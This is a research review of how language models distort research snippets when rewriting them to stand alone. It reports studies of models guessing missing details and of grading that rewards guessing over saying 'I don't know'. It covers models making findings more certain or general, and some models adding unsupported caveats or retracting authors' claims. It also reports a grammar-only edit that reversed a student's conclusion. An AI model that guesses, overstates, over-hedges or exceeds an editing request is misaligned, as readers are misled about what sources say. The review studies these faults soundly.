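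Newer models did much better than GPT-4, but that doesn't explain why full text did better here and worse in the earlier experiment, since GPT-4 also did better with full text in this test. Differences in the material and the measure are more likely reasons. A symbol in a lemma may be defined twenty pages earlier, in a paragraph that doesn't resemble the lemma, and a search can easily miss it. Peyronnet and colleagues also checked whether the rewrite included everything necessary, while SARI-add lowers a model's score for including more than a person did.

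A search can also return the wrong passage, which is worse than returning nothing. If a paper reports two experiments, the paragraph giving the first experiment's sample size will look highly relevant to a question about the second's. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models with passages in which a plausible wrong answer had replaced the correct one. The models were supposed to decline to answer, but prompting them to do so failed.

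QADecontext generates questions about the snippet only once, so if an answer introduces a new technical term, it generates no further question about that term. For example, the Dolores rewrite explains Dolores embeddings as embeddings "learned using a deep neural sequential model", which few readers will find clearer than the name. Raters judged that 45% of the pipeline's rewrites still lacked information or raised new questions, compared with 34% of the human ones.

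In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a set of theorem-proving problems taken from theoretical computer science papers, a model repeatedly checks for terms that the document doesn't explain but that a reader would need to understand the theorem or the definitions already added to it. Standard mathematical background doesn't count, so the process can stop. This method suits a problem sheet, where a page of definitions does no harm, but in a one-sentence snippet the definitions added in two or three rounds would obscure the finding.

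QADecontext can search a cited paper for missing information, but a tool can't do this if it has only the citing paper, perhaps because the cited one is behind a paywall. Peyronnet and colleagues avoid the problem by discarding lemmas whose added assumptions refer to outside work. After they introduced this and other filters, 52.8% of 677 lemmas from a new batch of papers passed. A search tool can't discard half its results so easily, so it has to show the snippet with a gap or let the model fill the gap from memory.

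### Filling the gap from memory

The 2023 experiment provides little evidence about what models do when a paper doesn't answer the question. The annotators produced 719 answers, and Newman and colleagues removed 232 of them because the answer was wrong or because the annotator had found none in the paper. The substitution tests therefore used only questions that someone had answered correctly, which won't be true of many questions in real use.

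*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) examined a related task, in which models extract claims from longer texts. It found that outside knowledge and invalid inferences were the two most common reasons a claim didn't follow from its source. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives an example of such an inference. Someone asked a system how much money a company had raised in December 2018. The retrieved text discussed 2018 but not fundraising, and the system replied that the company hadn't raised any. A model would make the same error in a rewrite if it described a trial as unblinded because the paper didn't mention blinding.

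Supplying some text can make a model less likely to decline a question it can't answer correctly. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested models on questions with and without retrieved passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of the questions without passages and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is expected, since many passages contained the answer. But when the passages didn't contain enough information, the models tended to give a wrong answer more often than they declined, especially when a question required combining several facts. They still answered correctly 35 to 62% of the time in these cases, partly because they had learned the answer in training. In a stand-alone rewrite, details recalled this way are unsupported by the source text even if they are correct.

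These models are two years old, and newer ones may decline more often. But more recent research explains in some detail how developers' training and grading methods lead models to guess.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Their explanation for such errors has two parts, one for each stage of training.

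In the first stage, called pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues compare producing true statements with the simpler task of telling true statements from false ones. Any model can serve as a judge for the simpler task: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. They test this judge, in theory, on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors, and prove that

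error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − (number of valid answers ÷ number of wrong ones) − δ.

The fraction is tiny when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates for each right one. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the training text, and ordinary pretraining keeps it small. So a model that can't distinguish true details from false ones will produce false ones, even if its training text contained no errors.

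Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can only memorize them. For these facts, the error rate after pretraining should be at least the share that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Snippets often leave out facts of this kind. A model can't work out from a general rule which hospital supplied the patients or who labelled a small dataset, and the paper may be the only place where the information appears. Errors are less likely for a famous corpus like CALLHOME because many papers describe it.

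The second stage, post-training, could teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit. They propose taking points off for wrong answers and telling the model how many. If a wrong answer loses nine points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure.

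Access to the source doesn't remove this incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues say their argument also applies to models that can search, because guessing is still rewarded whenever the search finds no convincing answer. A model rewriting a snippet is in the same position when the paper doesn't contain the missing information. The QADecontext prompt allowed the reply "No answer", but the models sometimes gave that reply when the answer was in the text they were given, as well as guessing when it wasn't.

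The argument is about exams, and nobody grades rewrites as right or wrong in quite that way. The idea that models carry habits from tests over to rewriting is therefore an inference, although the results with insufficient passages fit it well. The proof also leaves out errors that depend on context the model never received. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asked about phones, meaning landlines, and got an answer about mobiles. A snippet that mentions "the model" poses the same problem when the rewriter doesn't have the paper, because even a rewriter with more background knowledge can only guess which model is meant.

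Other researchers put more weight on human preferences. During post-training, people or models compare answers and reward the better one. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so models learn to sound sure. This may also help explain why rewrites drop hedges from findings. The effect is similar for missing details, because a rewrite that fills them in with a neat explanation looks more helpful than one that leaves them out.

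*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists a third explanation, a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every input. Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable. They say a program that looked up a fixed list of questions, did arithmetic, and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The two positions are less opposed than they sound, because Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the correct answer as a hallucination, which would presumably include "I don't know", while Kalai and colleagues accept it as a valid reply. Kalai and colleagues' view is more useful for stand-alone rewriting, because a tool nearly always has the harmless option of leaving the original phrase unchanged.

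### Newer models

The best recent estimate of how often models add wrong context comes from news articles. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, had Claude Opus 4.8 break articles into stand-alone claims and copy out the sentence behind each one. The error rate for restored context was 12%, counting cases where the model supplied the wrong person, organization, time or place. The diagnostics that needed human judgement used a sample of 300 claims, so the true rate could be a few points higher or lower. The error rate will probably be higher for research papers, because news articles are short and written for general readers. However, a tool that changes only a phrase or two has fewer chances to make mistakes.

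Small models often fail to make claims stand alone. In *Peerify*, Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) compared three programs for splitting peer reviews into self-contained claims. The best, the small open model Qwen3-4B, scored 0.524 for self-containment, with o4-mini as the judge checking for leftovers such as "the method" or "Figure 1". They still used Qwen3-4B for their dataset, partly because running a commercial model over every review would have cost much more. Anyone who wants to rewrite a whole literature will be tempted to use a small model for the same reason.

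Nobody seems to have run an equivalent test on research prose. *LemmaBench* covers mathematical statements and checks whether the added definitions are complete. The *Drift Inspector* review covered only claims from abstracts, which need little added context. Nobody appears to have repeated the QADecontext experiment with a model from 2025 or 2026, or counted how often such a model adds something false to a snippet from the body of a paper.

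## How often do models make findings sound more certain or more general?

When language models paraphrase a research finding in one sentence, between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases sound more or less certain than the original, depending on the model. When models summarize medical abstracts, the share of texts with a broad, present-tense conclusion can rise from 20% to 89%. Both results depend heavily on what the researchers counted as a change, and nobody seems to have tested whether rewriting claims to stand alone has similar effects.

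Certainty and generality can change separately, so a model can keep every hedge and still overgeneralize, or describe only the patients in the trial and still sound too certain. For example, "drug X may reduce relapse in adults" is uncertain but general, while "drug X reduced relapse in these 84 patients" is certain but specific.

### Measuring how certain a sentence sounds

Belem and colleagues define certainty distortion as the share of rewrites that sound more certain or less certain than their source. They first tried existing classifiers, which score one text at a time, but the scores barely changed when the wording was stronger. One classifier gave a finding a certainty score of 0.997 out of 1 with the verb "suggested" and 0.999 with "strongly support". So they had GPT-5.4 mini compare the source and the rewrite side by side, without labels, and pick one of five options from "Clearly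 A" to "Clearly B". The model judged each pair twice, with the order swapped. If its two answers favoured different texts, they counted the pair as a tie.

People disagree about how certain a claim sounds, which makes it hard to check a model's judgments of certainty. Belem and colleagues recruited annotators to compare 240 pairs and kept the answers of 129 annotators. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. GPT-5.4 mini's answers had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average answer, compared with 0.34 for a typical annotator. The model is a fair substitute for one annotator, but the annotators' answers are a noisy standard to check it against.

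The judge also finds differences between pairs written to be equally certain. In an early test with 100 such pairs, it marked nine rewrites as more certain and four as less certain. A model that never changed the certainty of a claim might therefore be marked as doing so in around 13% of its rewrites. This figure is only a rough guide because the test used a simpler prompt than the final one, and the three authors who reviewed pairs of this kind barely agreed about them. Still, the rates below are probably several percentage points too high.

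### How much paraphrases and news-style rewrites distort

Belem and colleagues gave five models 397 one-sentence findings from fields such as biology, psychology and computer science. One prompt asked for a paraphrase that avoided copying phrases, and another asked the model to rewrite the finding as a New York Times journalist would. They also used 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, and picked half of those sentences because they expressed uncertainty.

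| Model | Finding, paraphrased | Finding, as news | X-ray sentence, paraphrased | Increases per decrease (findings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 1.0 |

In a typical case of added certainty, the source stated that the happiness people get from having a child "may be strongest" at first, and Gemini changed this to "is strongest". Another paraphrase changed "we show" to "our analysis proves".

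Most of the shifts were slight. When Belem and colleagues counted only the "clearly" answers, the rates for news-style rewrites fell from 44–75% to 4.3–15.6%. Four of the five models still made clear increases 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as clear decreases. For a stand-alone rewrite, the lower range is probably the better guide to serious errors. Dropping a "may" rules out possibilities that the source allowed, while changing "show" to "demonstrate" at most makes the claim sound a little firmer.

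Even an unbiased model would make heavily hedged text sound somewhat more certain, because a hedged sentence has more room to become certain than to become vaguer. To account for this, Belem and colleagues compared the least certain quarter of the findings with the most certain quarter. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50 to 75% of the least certain findings, but lowered it for only 20 to 50% of the most certain ones. Claude and Gemini also strengthened about a fifth of the findings that were already stated confidently.

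Shortening explains some of the increase, because hedges are easy to cut, but not all of it. Several models still raised certainty in 45 to 55% of news-style rewrites that were within one word of the source's length.

Larger models distorted findings less often in some families. On news-style rewrites, distortion fell from 74.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 66.8% with Sonnet 4.6 and 55.7% with Opus 4.7. It also fell from 75.3% to 69.5% between two Gemini models, but rose from 44.3% with GPT-5.4 nano to 46.1% with the full GPT-5.4. The full GPT-5.4 made 15.1% of its rewrites sound more certain and 31% sound less certain. GPT-5.4 mini also lowered certainty more often than it raised it on this task, but both models mostly raised certainty on X-ray sentences.

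After testing single sentences, Belem and colleagues tested 500 whole abstracts. The models changed the certainty of 15 to 25% of the claims they kept in the paraphrase or summary, and they raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. The judge for this test first had to match claims between two long texts, and no human panel has validated it.

### Repeated rewriting, and asking the model to stop

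A claim may go through several models before anyone reads it, such as when one tool extracts it and another summarizes it. Belem and colleagues imitated this by having each model paraphrase its own output five times. For scientific findings, nearly all of the distortion happened in the first round, but for X-ray sentences it kept growing, always toward greater certainty. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one round and 40% after five. In one chain, the wording about tiny pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs) changed from "could be" there to "may be present" to "are present".

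The X-ray sentences had about three times as many hedging words as the findings (4.84 per 100 words against 1.54), so a model had more left to remove after the first round. That may explain the difference, but the two sets of sentences also differ in many other ways.

Telling the model not to do it helps only partly. Belem and colleagues added three instructions, one after another: to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three in place, the average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news-style rewrites. (If about 13 points of each paraphrase figure are judge error, the instructions removed a bit over a quarter of the real distortion, not a fifth.)

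The certainty instruction mainly changed the direction of the errors. Without it, paraphrases became more certain 1.4 times as often as they became less certain, and with it the two were equally common. The average certainty across a large collection of claims would then be about right, but someone who acts on a single rewrite could still be misled about how certain the finding is.

### Why certainty rises

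One of three explanations Belem and colleagues consider is that models have learned the habits of different genres. Science journalism favours confident language, so a model asked for news would use it. Claude and Gemini did start using phrases such as "scientists have discovered". But genre can't be the full explanation, because plain paraphrases also changed the claims.

Post-training may also lead models to make findings sound more certain, because it favors confident answers. Belem and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, which found that models developed a preference for certain-sounding words after post-training and that human preference data penalized expressions of uncertainty. But that study used question answering, and no one has compared rewrites from the same model before and after post-training.

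The third explanation is prior belief. A model might strengthen claims that fit what it learned in training and weaken claims that don't. Belem and colleagues tested this by asking the models about each finding, scoring how far the answer supported or opposed it, and comparing the score with the change in certainty. The correlation was about −0.1, which they treat as no meaningful link. Tool developers therefore can't assume that models will distort only the claims they would contradict when asked. Familiar phrasing could still matter. A general finding resembles many sentences in the training text, so a model may use the usual wording regardless of how it answers questions about the claim, while fewer sentences resemble one about a single patient's chest. This would fit the lower rates for X-ray reports, but it is a guess.

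### From "these patients had" to "patients have"

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models for *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. Of these, 4,300 were summaries of abstracts and 600 were summaries of full medical articles. Human coders marked whether each source and each summary contained any of three kinds of broad conclusion. One kind, the generic, is a present-tense claim about a whole category with no quantifier such as "most" or "75%".

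| Kind of broadening | In the source | In a model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| To a generic | Among patients who had a hip or knee replaced, aspirin led to more blood clots within 90 days than enoxaparin did | Enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after these operations |
| To the present tense | Caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them |
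| To advice | Results support the Mediterranean diet for people who already have heart disease | The diet "should be considered" for such patients |

Overall, the odds of a broad conclusion were twice as high in summaries as in the original abstracts. Models differed widely, most clearly on 100 medical abstracts, only 20 of which had a broad conclusion.

| Model | Summaries with a broad conclusion, simple request | Same, told not to introduce inaccuracies |
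|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarizing science because its results didn't differ significantly from the abstracts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries contained twice as many broad conclusions as the medical originals, and the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.064), so the sample may have been too small to detect it. They also warn that newer models did worse than older ones. That holds for LLaMA and, less clearly, for Claude, but ChatGPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4 Turbo. The newest model in the study dates from early 2025, so the trend is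 weak evidence about models from late 2026.

In every row of the breakdown by type, published for the four older models, the number of summaries counted as overgeneralized equals the number that moved from the past tense to the present. Generics are in the present tense by definition, so turning a past-tense claim into a generic also changes its tense. In practice, then, the headline numbers track verb tense. Some of these shifts matter a great deal. One source reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide beat a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, and LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for that group. Others are mild, such as "was associated" becoming "is associated".

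Hedges don't prevent this kind of broadening. The sentence about coffee begins with "The results suggest" but is still about coffee drinkers in general.

### Experts, and the request for accuracy

Peters and Chin-Yee compared 100 summaries of medical papers, written by specialists for *NEJM Journal Watch*, with summaries of the same articles from GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). If 20% of the expert summaries had a broad conclusion, this odds ratio would correspond to about 55% of the models' summaries, which is less than three times as many. The experts were a demanding comparison because they write for other doctors and have little reason to exaggerate, and their summaries weren't significantly broader than the articles.

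Telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies multiplied the odds of a broad conclusion by 1.90 compared with a simple request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. Peters and Chin-Yee cautiously suggest that this resembles how people think of a pink elephant when told not to. Summary length could also explain the result. A summary counted as broad if it contained even one broad conclusion, and the analysis didn't adjust for length, so a prompt that produced longer summaries would have led to more of them being counted as broad.

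Either way, the result is consistent with the modest success of the prompts that Belem and colleagues tried. Their last instruction named the property to preserve, whereas "Do not introduce any inaccuracies" doesn't mention scope. A model could follow it exactly and still change "was" to "is".

### How readers take a generic

Changing a finding from the past tense to a generic matters because readers take the generic to apply more widely. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 432 people one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine. Each conclusion appeared as a generic ("Statins reduce…"), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely it applied on a five-point scale, from only the people studied to all people. Across all participants, including the two models, past-tense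 versions scored 0.36 points lower than generics, and hedged versions scored 0.30 points lower.

Psychologists rated generics 0.32 points narrower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points narrower. A researcher who writes "statins reduce" may therefore mean something narrower than most readers understand. ChatGPT-5 rated generics 0.25 points broader than laypeople did, and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them 0.53 points broader. Peters and colleagues had predicted that laypeople would give broader ratings than the models.

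They also asked which wording would best report a significant finding with a medium effect. Among the human participants, 64% chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its responses, often justifying it as clear and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek, like the human participants, usually chose "this study suggests". Answering a survey is different from rewriting text, so the chatbots' answers are weak evidence about why summaries contain generics. The human results are more useful because past-tense conclusions scored slightly higher for credibility than generics (by 0.05 points), which means a tool can keep the past tense without losing readers' trust.

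### Does a lower temperature help?

Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses when it picks each word. At 0 it always picks the most likely word (greedy decoding). Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend 0 for important work. But Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding raised distortion by 9 to 20% across their five models compared with sampling at temperature 1, and most of the extra changes made findings sound more certain.

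The different measures could explain this without either result being wrong. If the source says that drug X "may have reduced relapse" and the model writes that it "reduced relapse", the tense is still past, so Peters and Chin-Yee's coders would see no broadening, while the certainty judge would record an increase. A model run at low temperature could easily preserve tenses while dropping hedges.

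The tasks also differ in how much copying they allow. A model summarizing an abstract may reuse the abstract's words, and the most likely next word is often the one in the source. Belem and colleagues told models to avoid copying in one task and to write like a journalist in the other. When a model has to replace the original wording, the most likely substitute may be a plainer and more confident phrase. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would predict that stand-alone rewriting exaggerates certainty less, since a good rewrite copies most of the snippet.

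Differences between the models are a less convincing explanation. LLaMA 3.3 70B appears in both studies, and greedy decoding increased its certainty distortion more than any other model's. However, Peters and Chin-Yee collected only 400 of their 4,900 summaries at temperature 0, so their estimate for generality depends on a small part of their data. Researchers could settle the conflict with little effort by scoring one set of outputs for both tense and certainty at both settings. Until then, people building a tool have some reason to expect that temperature 0 will help keep claims from becoming more general, but no reason to expect that it will help preserve hedges.

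### Models that add too much caution

Recent GPT models can make the opposite mistake and add qualifications that the text doesn't support. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang et al., 2026) gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers written before ChatGPT, and asked them to revise each one so that it would hold up under peer review. It counted the qualifications that nothing in the paragraph supported, such as a new doubt about the method. In paragraphs that analysed results, the originals had 0.04 of these per 100 words, compared with 0.08 in Claude Opus 5.5's revisions, 0.47 in GPT-5.5's and 1.30 in GPT-6 Astra's.

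GPT-6 Astra also softened 38% of the authors' claims and retracted 7.9%, writing that they didn't hold or hadn't been shown. Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted 0.4%. The gap in retractions grew when the models reviewed a paragraph themselves before revising it. After one round, GPT-6 Astra retracted 25% of the claims and Claude Opus 5.5 retracted 1.2%.

How much caution models add depends on the request. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, none of the 12 models exceeded the authors' own level of unsupported qualifications. When the prompt asked for a "scientifically accurate" paragraph without mentioning review, GPT-6 Astra reached about 80% of the level it showed when peer review was mentioned. General requests for accuracy therefore led to broader conclusions in models from 2023 to 2025 and to more unsupported qualifications in some models from 2026. These results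 come from different tasks, and one text could show both faults, but neither result supports relying on "be accurate" in a prompt.

Some of the caution was justified. Two doctoral students checked a sample of GPT-6 Astra's changes against the full papers. Of 18 changes that both students called retractions, both judged 13 warranted and one unnecessary, and none of the 18 concerned a claim that both thought well supported. The added qualifications were warranted less often. Of 60, both students judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. A warranted retraction helps an author revising a paper, but it is an error in a stand-alone rewrite, because the reader would believe that the paper had made the weaker claim.

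Four doctoral students thought the authors sounded more certain in versions that GPT-6 Astra had polished than in versions it had revised to meet a reviewer's likely concerns. The average ratings were 4.35 and 3.38 on a scale of one to five. Two AI reviewers' overall scores dropped by 0.82 points out of ten when another model deleted the qualifications.

The polishing result is encouraging because a stand-alone rewrite is closer to polishing than to a defence against reviewers. But it doesn't prove that polishing preserves certainty, since models still softened 3 to 11% of claims when polishing, and the measures of caution don't count claims that became stronger.

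### The human baseline

People exaggerate research too, including those in the researchers' own university press offices. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the papers behind them. Among the releases to which each comparison applied, 40% gave more direct advice than the paper, 33% made a stronger causal claim from correlational data, and 36% went further in applying animal or laboratory results to humans. The corresponding shares among 668 news stories were 36%, 39% and 47%.

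These rates can change. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the work with press releases from 2014 and 2015, and found rates of 51% for advice, 27% for causal claims and 21% for human relevance. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that causal overstatement fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after the original study attracted wide publicity. However, the uncertainty ranges overlap (16 to 45% and 6 to 25%), and the fall may have had causes other than the publicity.

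These percentages aren't directly comparable with those for language models. Sumner and colleagues counted upward steps on a seven-point scale for causal claims, on which "might increase" ranks above "linked to". Bratton and colleagues cite later work in which readers didn't consistently tell those two levels apart, so readers may not notice some of the counted exaggerations. Press officers also have aims other than preserving a paper's exact meaning.

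The closest comparison comes from Belem and colleagues, who also ran their judge on news sentences that people had written about the same 397 findings. It found a change in certainty in 23.9% of these sentences, compared with 44.3 to 75.3% for the models' news-style rewrites. The journalists had more context and weren't told to compress one finding into one sentence, so this comparison isn't controlled either. Still, it is evidence against the idea that models merely reproduce the average distortion of science news.

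### What carries over to stand-alone rewriting

Rates should be lower for stand-alone rewrites, which need only light editing, than for paraphrases that must avoid the original phrasing. The size of the difference depends on how consistently models leave words alone when asked to, since they don't always do so.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. Some prompts asked for grammar corrections only, or for the fewest possible edits. One student had concluded that since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons, perhaps America is not ready". A Claude Haiku model, asked to correct only the grammar, reversed the comparison so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. In the same sentence, it kept the conclusion that America was not ready, but dropped "perhaps" and added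 the condition "until we can implement them efficiently".

Abdulhai and colleagues turned each essay into an embedding, which places texts with similar content close together. The models' edits moved the essays further than the students' own revisions did, and in a common direction, even under the lightest instructions. But embeddings depend on vocabulary as well as meaning, and Abdulhai and colleagues don't report how many grammar-only edits changed a conclusion. The models had also received an expert's comments on each essay, which may have led to larger changes. The study shows that telling a model to edit lightly doesn't guarantee a light edit, but it doesn't measure how often the instruction fails on a sentence from a paper.

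Rewriting a claim to stand alone carries its own risk of distortion because the model has to replace "we". In the news task, GPT-5.4 nano had the lowest distortion of the five models, and Belem and colleagues noticed that it mostly kept the source's "we find" and its verbs. A model that replaces "we" with the authors' names can easily change "find" to "demonstrate" or "discovered" as well.

References to the people studied carry a similar risk. To make "These patients had fewer relapses" stand alone, the model has to replace "these patients". "The 84 adults in the trial" keeps the claim's scope, but "patients with mild disease" with a present-tense verb turns the claim into a generic. Done well, the task helps prevent overgeneralization because it restores limits that the snippet lacks. Keeping the tense and the reporting verb fixed would prevent many of the changes in this section, and a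 program can check both more easily than meaning.

The evidence also lags behind the models now in use. The most capable models that Belem and colleagues tested for certainty were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The tests of generality in summaries ended in March 2025. Liao and colleagues included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but measured only excess caution. None of these studies covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

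## Why is a self-contained claim harder to check against its source?

A reader with the paper can check a verbatim quotation by searching for a few of its words. If the words aren't there, the quotation is wrong. If they are, the reader can check the surrounding sentences for missing context. For the drug X snippet, a search for "may have reduced relapse" leads to one sentence, and the text just before it explains what "it" and "this group" refer to. The stand-alone rewrite includes that information, which makes it easier to understand than the snippet but harder to compare with the paper.

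### What the rewrite takes away

Searching the source for a claim's exact words is less conclusive when the claim has been reworded. The phrase "20 mg of drug X may have reduced relapse" appears nowhere in the imaginary paper, even though the rewrite is faithful. A reader who can't find the phrase has to look for a similar passage and decide whether it makes the same claim.

Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, measured how rewording affects the time needed to check a claim. They had GPT-4 answer questions with quotations from web sources and then reword the same answers. Annotators took over 40% longer to judge whether the sources supported each sentence when the answers were reworded. They took about three times as long as with the quotations when GPT-4 wrote without sources and another program looked for supporting passages afterwards, which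 was the slowest system to check. Part of the 40% increase arose because the reworded sentences had slightly more citations to check (1.33 each, against 1.19).

The rewordings were supposed to add no information, so the 40% doesn't account for checking added context. The annotators also had pointers to short supporting quotations, whereas a reader who has only a reference must first find the passage. But a good stand-alone rewrite keeps most of the original words, so a search for "reduced relapse" would still find the passage. The questions came from web searches, Wikipedia and medical advice, and nobody appears to have timed the same comparison with research papers.

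A rewrite is also harder to check because the facts added to the snippet could come from anywhere in the paper. The drug's name might be in the title, the dose and duration in the methods, the severity in the rules for admitting patients, and the number of adults in a table. An ordinary citation is little help because, as *SemanticCite* (2025) points out, it refers to the whole paper and leaves the reader to find the relevant section. Even the right section can be confusing, since a trial might enrol 90 adults, treat 87 and analyse 84, and all three numbers would be correct counts of slightly different groups.

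A self-contained rewrite also makes missing information harder to notice. Anyone who reads "it may have reduced relapse in this group" knows to ask which group. But if a rewrite leaves out that the patients had mild disease, the sentence still looks complete.

Human authors have made this mistake on a large scale. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a short letter from 1980 reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotic drugs and had no history of addiction. Later authors often cited the letter as evidence that opioids aren't addictive. The paper cites a 2017 analysis by Leung and colleagues, which found that fewer than 20% of the citations mentioned that the patients were in hospital. "Opioids rarely cause addiction" makes sense on its own, so readers have no reason to look for a missing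 condition, whereas "Addiction was rare in these patients" would at least have made them wonder which patients.

### Six added details

The rewrite of the drug X snippet adds six details: the drug, its dose, the number of adults, the severity of their disease, the length of treatment, and the name of the team behind the earlier trial. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gets each detail right 97% of the time and that the errors are independent. The chance that all six are right is 0.97⁶, or about 83%, so about one such rewrite in six would contain at least one error.

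Real errors are probably correlated. If the paper reports two trials and the model takes its details from the wrong one, the number of adults, the severity and the duration could all be wrong at once. If all six details were always right or wrong together, 97% of rewrites would be free of errors. The share can't fall below 82%, because six risks of 3% add up to 18%. Whether or not errors cluster, 1,000 rewrites would contain about 180 wrong details, but independent errors would affect about 167 rewrites and fully clustered errors only 30. Clustered errors would be harder to notice, though, because the wrong details would be consistent with one another.

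A reader also has to check that the details in a rewrite belong together, even if each one appears somewhere in the paper. Suppose the paper reports one trial of 84 adults treated for 12 weeks and another of 150 adults treated for 24 weeks. If a rewrite describes "84 adults treated for 24 weeks", a search of the paper will find both numbers, but no such trial took place.

Checking the name of the earlier trial can require looking beyond the paper. Here the name is quick to check, because the reference list shows that number 12 is by Baker and colleagues. But sentences in scientific papers often cite several works at once, which makes tracing the evidence by hand laborious, according to *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* (2025). If the snippet had cited "[12, 13]", someone might have had to open both papers to find out which one was the trial. And if the rewrite had also described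 Baker's trial as "a year-long trial of 300 adults", the support for that description might be only in Baker's paper. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (2026), a report on a competition in checking scientific claims, notes that checking claims against cited works often means retrieving and examining entire papers.

*How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) classifies a citation error as "Partial Evidence" when the cited paper supports only part of a claim and doesn't show whether the rest is true. A rewrite that combines a finding from one paper with a description from another fits this label if it cites only the first paper, even if everything it says is true.

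### Each detail narrows the support

Added details reduce the number of documents that can confirm a claim. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) uses this effect to define the minimal rewrite as the one that the most documents fully support, among all rewrites that make the claim stand alone.

Gunjal and Durrett give the example of a claim that Ann Jansson won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. The name alone is ambiguous, so a checker (a program that judges whether a text supports a claim) could match the claim to a page about a different Ann Jansson. Adding "the Swedish footballer" shows which one the claim is about. They also consider a longer description, "the Swedish footballer born on 6 May 1957 who played for Hammarby IF". To support this version, a document must also confirm her birth date and club, and many documents about the right person won't mention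 the date.

In symbols, let E(m) be the set of documents that fully support a rewrite m. If we add a detail d, then

E(m and d) ⊆ E(m),

because any document that supports the longer claim also supports the shorter one. The set can shrink or stay the same, but it can't grow.

Few documents often support a research finding, perhaps only the paper that reports it. Adding a single detail from elsewhere can then leave no single document that supports the whole claim. In the CALLHOME example, one paper may support the finding and another the description of the corpus, with no document supporting both.

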